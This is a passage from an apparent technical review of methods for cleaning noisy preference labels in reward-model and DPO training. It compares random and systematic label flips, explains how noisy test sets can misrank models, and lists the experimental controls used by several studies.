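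Real datasets also contain errors before anyone adds flips. By the earlier estimate for HH-RLHF, flipping 20% of the labels leaves about 35% wrong, and flipping 40% leaves about 45% wrong. The 40% test falls on the steepest part of the curve, where even a method that catches few of the flips can gain many points. A large gain on that test is therefore weak evidence of a large gain on the original data.

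Gao and colleagues also found that their three types of annotator did similar harm at the same noise rate, and concluded that the rate matters more than the type. But all three types pick the better response more than half the time on every pair, so collecting enough labels for each pair would always reveal the right order. That isn't true when annotators share a habit that makes most of their labels wrong on some pairs. When Xu and colleagues tied 40% of the flips to simple features such as length, DPO's accuracy on clean test pairs dropped to nearly 50%.

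The same study tested some remedies. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model generally didn't help, and more dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training) did significant harm. Filtering helped with two of the three types. The filter kept a pair only if the large reward model gave the better response a probability above a threshold. A threshold of 0.8 (a score gap of 1.39) removed more than half of the pairs and consistently improved the win rate for the annotators whose errors cluster in close pairs. A threshold of 0.99 removed too much data and made the results worse.

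The filter did not help with random flips because it used only the size of the gap and ignored the recorded labels. This result doesn't extend to all filters. A small-loss filter compares the label with the model's prediction, so it can find some random flips.

The filter's failure on random flips is still useful as a control. It discarded as many pairs and kept as many easy ones as it did with the other two annotators, but the noise rate stayed the same and the win rate didn't improve. The gains with those annotators therefore probably came from lower noise, not from a smaller or easier dataset. However, the filter used the same reward model that was used to define the true preferences and judge the results. Developers have no such model, so these gains are closer to a best case than to what they should expect.

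### Why random flips are an easy test

Many cleaning papers add noise only by flipping labels at random. Zhang and colleagues did this to test CRM, *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* to test PACMR-DPO, and Luo and colleagues to test RW-DPO on language models. The theory in the RW-DPO paper helps explain why such tests are limited.

Luo and colleagues use a linear model in which a pair's margin is a weighted sum of its features, θ·φ. The features φ might describe how much more accurate or polite the first response is than the second, and the weights θ measure how much people value each difference. The direction of θ (the relative sizes of the weights) determines which response ranks higher, while its length affects only how strong the preferences are.

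Random flips change the probability of a recorded label for the first response to

$$q=\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\,\sigma(\theta\cdot\varphi)$$

As long as the flip rate ε is below 50%, q still rises with θ·φ. With 30% flips, a true preference of 95% appears as 68%, which is weaker but still favours the same response. If the features are also spread evenly in all directions, such as Gaussian features with equal variance, plain DPO with unlimited data learns a θ that points in the correct direction but is too short. Luo and colleagues expect this to hold for finite data but do not prove it.

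The simulation results are consistent with the argument. With random flips at rates from 10% to 40%, the average angle between the learned and true θ was 22° for DPO and between 21° and 22° for all the robust methods. Training on the correct labels gave 9°, so the flips made the direction less precise, and none of the robust methods recovered that precision. They mostly corrected the length of the learned θ. RW-DPO reduced the total error, which counts both length and direction, from 63% of the length of the true θ to 38%.

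Systematic errors gave a different result. The researchers made flips more likely on pairs with high values of a feature unrelated to the true preference, and used features with a skewed distribution. DPO then learned a wrong direction:

| Labels flipped | DPO | RW-DPO | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16° | 14° | 9° |
| 20% | 24° | 22° | 9° |
| 30% | 37° | 36° | 9° |
| 40% | 58° | 59° | 9° |

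RW-DPO had the smallest average angle of the methods compared, but it removed only a small part of the error, even though the researchers had tuned it on correctly labeled pairs. At 40%, it did no better than DPO.

In the language-model experiments, too, flipped labels weakened what the model learned but hardly changed its direction, meaning which responses it ranked higher. After two passes through the data, flipping 30% of the labels had lowered DPO's accuracy on clean test pairs only from 66.7% to 65.3%, but had lowered its win rate from 50.0% to 34.5%.

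Longer training can more than make up for injected label flips. DPO trained for two passes with 20% of labels flipped had a win rate of 41.7% against the common reference model, compared with 37.8% for DPO trained for one pass on unflipped labels.

The paper's main result for RW-DPO, that its win rate did not fall as the flip rate rose, also depends on the number of passes. It held after two passes, but after one pass, with a lower threshold for distrusting labels, the win rate fell from 48.8% with no labels flipped to 31.6% with 30% flipped.

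A test with randomly flipped labels therefore shows whether a method can strengthen a preference that is already roughly correct, but not whether it would correct a preference for broken links shared by most annotators.

When researchers flip labels on purpose, they can count exactly how many of the flips a method finds, but the result depends heavily on the setting. When Luo and colleagues flipped only clear-cut pairs in their simulations, RW-DPO flagged 95% of the flips, and 91% of its flags were correct. In their language-model experiment with 20% random flips, it flagged 31% of the flips, and 40% of its flags were correct.

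### SelectiveRM and its supposedly clean data

An experimenter who deliberately flips labels also has to assume that the original labels are correct. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) made this assumption about three popular datasets when they tested their method, SelectiveRM, in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*.

SelectiveRM trains a reward model on a rating for each response instead of on pairs. It uses optimal transport, a mathematical method for finding the cheapest way to match one collection of things to another. Here the method matches recorded ratings to the model's predicted ratings. Matching the rating of response i to the prediction for response j costs

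$$C_{ij}=\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert^2+\ell(r_i,\hat r_j)$$

where z is a numerical representation of the text, r the recorded rating, r̂ the predicted one and ℓ a measure of how much the two ratings differ. A match is cheap if the texts are similar and the ratings agree.

Ordinary optimal transport has to match every rating, including the wrong ones. Partial transport matches only a share κ of the total and chooses the matches that cost least:

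$$\min_T\sum_{i,j}T_{ij}C_{ij}\quad\text{with}\quad\sum_{i,j}T_{ij}=\kappa$$

T_ij is the amount matched between i and j. No response can account for more than 1/N of the total, where N is the number of responses.

Suppose that ten responses have equal weight and that one of them, an excellent response, has a wrongly recorded rating of 0. The model predicts 0.9 for this response and similar values for responses like it. Any match for the wrong rating is poor, because similar responses have predictions far from 0 and responses with low predictions have very different texts. With κ = 0.9, the solution with the smallest total mismatch leaves this rating out. The model then updates only on the matched ratings, and the process repeats.

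SelectiveRM would be the same as the small-loss filter with a fixed removal share if each rating could be matched only to its own response. Like that filter, it depends on a good estimate of the noise rate, because the best κ is roughly 1 minus the flip rate.

Pan and colleagues converted the ratings to high or low, flipped some of them in the training sets and left the test sets unchanged. The table gives the mean squared error on the test sets, where lower is better. ILDE is the strongest of the other methods overall.

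| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.083 | 0.120 | 0.089 |
| Co-teaching | 0.080 | 0.116 | 0.082 |
| ILDE | 0.066 | 0.108 | 0.062 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.063 | 0.107 | 0.057 |

SelectiveRM clearly improves on ordinary training, but its lead over ILDE is small on two of the datasets. On HelpSteer, ILDE had a lower mean absolute error than SelectiveRM (0.077 versus 0.087).

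A version of SelectiveRM whose cost ignored the texts did almost as well, with errors of 0.065, 0.109 and 0.062. This is hard to explain. Under the formula as written, shuffling all the ratings among the responses would not change the loss, so the model should have learned nothing about individual responses. The experiment presumably included something that the description leaves out.

The researchers also trained two language models with the reward models and used DeepSeek-V3 to judge their safety. On HarmBench, a test with harmful requests, the safety score rose from 0.727 to 0.745 for a Qwen model and from 0.953 to 0.965 for a Llama model. These gains are small, and the results include no measure of variation between runs.

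To justify treating the test labels as correct, Pan and colleagues ran Cleanlab, a tool for finding label errors, on five datasets. It flagged 3.6% of the labels in HelpSteer, 6.1% in UltraFeedback and 1.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF, compared with 39.0% in HH-RLHF and 47.8% in SHP, another dataset labelled by people. They treated the labels in the first three as reliable substitutes for the true preferences.

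These rates may reflect the form of the labels more than errors in them. HH-RLHF appears in their list with 321,600 samples, exactly twice its 160,800 training pairs, so they seem to have treated each response as a separate sample labelled "chosen" or "rejected". A mediocre response can correctly be chosen in one pair and rejected in another, so nobody could reliably predict the label from the response alone. A classifier that had learned nothing would dispute about half of the labels, which is close to the rate for SHP. Ratings are easier to predict because they describe a single response.

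A low rate doesn't prove that labels are correct either. If an AI judge consistently rates longer answers too highly, a classifier can learn that pattern and fail to flag it. Yeh and Li considered UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2, the successor to HelpSteer, noisy enough to clean. Majority removal gave its largest gain on PKU-SafeRLHF, which had the lowest rate in the Cleanlab test.

Another concern is that the text representations come from a public reward model. If that model had already trained on the same datasets, its representations would contain traces of the original labels, which would make the injected flips easier to recognise.

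### What a noisy test set measures

Some studies test on held-out pairs with their recorded labels, errors included. A model matches a recorded label either when both are right or when both are wrong. If the model is right with probability a and the test labels have random flips at rate ε, its measured accuracy is

$$a(1-\varepsilon)+(1-a)\varepsilon=\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\,a$$

If 25% of the labels are flipped, a perfect model would score only 75%. A model that is right 80% of the time scores 0.80 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 65%, and one that is right 75% of the time scores 62.5%. The better model still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from 5 points to 2.5.

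Smaller gaps take more data to detect. If the two models make their mistakes independently, it takes about 560 test pairs for the gap to reach twice its standard error when the labels are correct, but about 2,240 when 25% of the labels are flipped.

The formula can also be used in reverse to estimate true accuracy from measured accuracy. On HH-RLHF's test pairs, without added flips, Zhang and colleagues measured an accuracy of 68.1% for the standard reward model and 72.4% for CRM. If 24.5% of those labels were random errors, the true accuracies would be about 85% and 94%, and CRM's advantage would be twice the measured one.

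But this works only if the errors in the test labels are unrelated to the models' errors. Suppose instead that 25% of the test labels are wrong because annotators preferred responses with broken links. A model trained on cleaned data has not learned this preference and is right 80% of the time on every kind of pair. A model trained on the original data is also right 80% of the time where the labels are correct, but on the mislabeled pairs it makes the same mistake as the annotators 80% of the time.

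| Training data | True accuracy | Accuracy on the noisy test set |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned | 80% | 65% |
| Original | 65% | 80% |

The test now ranks the worse model first. The two models differ only on the link pairs, so even a few of these pairs would reverse the order. A larger test set wouldn't help, because it would contain the same error.

For the same reason, discarding the few labels from annotators who checked the links would raise the measured accuracy while making the model worse.

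### Relabelling a sample

Relabelling pairs can reveal real errors without assuming the dataset is clean. Relabellers need random samples of both flagged and unflagged pairs to measure how many flags are right and how many errors a method misses. They shouldn't see the recorded label or know which sample a pair comes from.

Relabellers' own errors can substantially change the estimate of how many wrong labels a method finds. Suppose a method flags 20% of a dataset, and a relabeller disputes 60% of the flagged labels and 20% of the unflagged ones. If the relabeller is always right, the method has found 43% of the wrong labels. If the relabeller is right only 85% of the time, and makes mistakes independently of the errors in the dataset, the formula for noisy tests implies that about 64% of the flagged labels and 7% of the unflagged ones are wrong. In that case, the method has found 69% of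 the wrong labels.

Estimating the missed errors also takes a large sample. With 200 unflagged pairs, that 7% estimate could reflect a true rate anywhere from zero to about 15%. With 2,000 pairs, the margin of error falls to around 2.5 points either way.

The Fudan study's comparison with GPT-4 is the best example of this kind of test, although it relied on a single model as the relabeller. Such a test can go wrong, as with RLTHF's flipped labels, where the reward model that supplied the "correct" labels had been trained on the disputed ones. It would be better to have several people carefully label each pair, which could also separate errors from contested pairs. Yeh and Li suggest building a benchmark with some human-verified labels, so that researchers could measure the accuracy of cleaning directly.

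### Controls for comparing trained models

Comparing the language models trained after cleaning comes closest to measuring what developers care about. But cleaning also changes the amount of data, the length of training and often the loss, any of which can affect the result. Seven controls would make the comparison more convincing.

The most basic comparison is with a model trained on the uncleaned data, and practically every study includes it. Experimenters who inject flips should also train on the unflipped labels to measure how much the flips hurt performance. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, flipping 10% of the labels lowered DPO's win rate by 4.1 points, while RW-DPO was 7.5 points better than DPO on the flipped data. At least 3.4 points of RW-DPO's gain must therefore have come from something other than undoing the flips.

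Researchers testing a method that discards pairs should also train on data with the same number of pairs removed at random. This shows how much of the gain comes from a smaller dataset or a shorter training run. Selective DPO approximated this control by tracking an ordinary training run with the pairs in random order.

Label smoothing takes little computation and makes a model less confident without identifying any errors. With no added label flips, Zhang and colleagues' standard reward model scored 66.5 on RewardBench, compared with 69.8 for label smoothing, 74.0 for rDPO's loss and 77.6 for CRM. Changing the loss to rDPO's therefore gave about two thirds of CRM's gain without filtering or a second model. RE-PO, which begins as label smoothing, was never compared with label smoothing.

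If an outside judge picks the pairs to remove, the test should include a control in which the same judge relabels the whole dataset. If relabeling works as well as removal, the gain probably comes from the judge's preferences, and the original labels add little. Yeh and Li included this control without describing it that way. They flipped every label that a judge disputed, which left only the judge's labels, apart from ties. GPT-4o's labels did worse than the original ones on all four datasets, so the original labels contained useful information that GPT-4o's did not.

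Repeating an experiment with several random seeds shows how much the results vary by chance. In Luo and colleagues' main comparison, the standard deviation over three runs ranged from 0.2 to 2.9 points, so a two-point lead from a single run is very little evidence that one method is better.

Researchers should also choose their settings before they see the test results, using only information that developers would have. For example, the share of the data that CRM removed depended on how many labels the researchers had flipped, which a developer wouldn't know.

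The evaluator should be independent of the cleaning method. If the same reward model filters the data and judges the answers, any bias it has toward long responses affects both steps, and the model trained on the cleaned data may win just because it writes more. A different evaluator helps only if it doesn't share that bias.

The table shows which controls five of the studies used in their main experiments.

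| Control | Gap filter of Gao and colleagues | PrefCleanBench | CRM | RW-DPO | SelectiveRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncleaned data | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Random removal of equal size | no | no | no | not needed, keeps all pairs | no |
| Label smoothing | no | no | yes | yes | only a variant |
| Relabelling by the same judge | no | yes, by flipping | no outside judge | no outside judge | no outside judge |
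| Several seeds | 5 to 10 | no | none shown | 3 | none shown |
| Settings fixed before testing | results shown for a range | yes, except for the reward gap and IFD methods | no | yes, after trial runs at one flip rate | unclear |
| Unrelated evaluator | no | partly | yes | yes | yes |

RW-DPO has the most complete set of controls, but its language-model tests with added noise used only random flips. None of the four methods that discard data was compared with random removal, although this control needs no new labels and only one more training run for each dataset and share of data removed.
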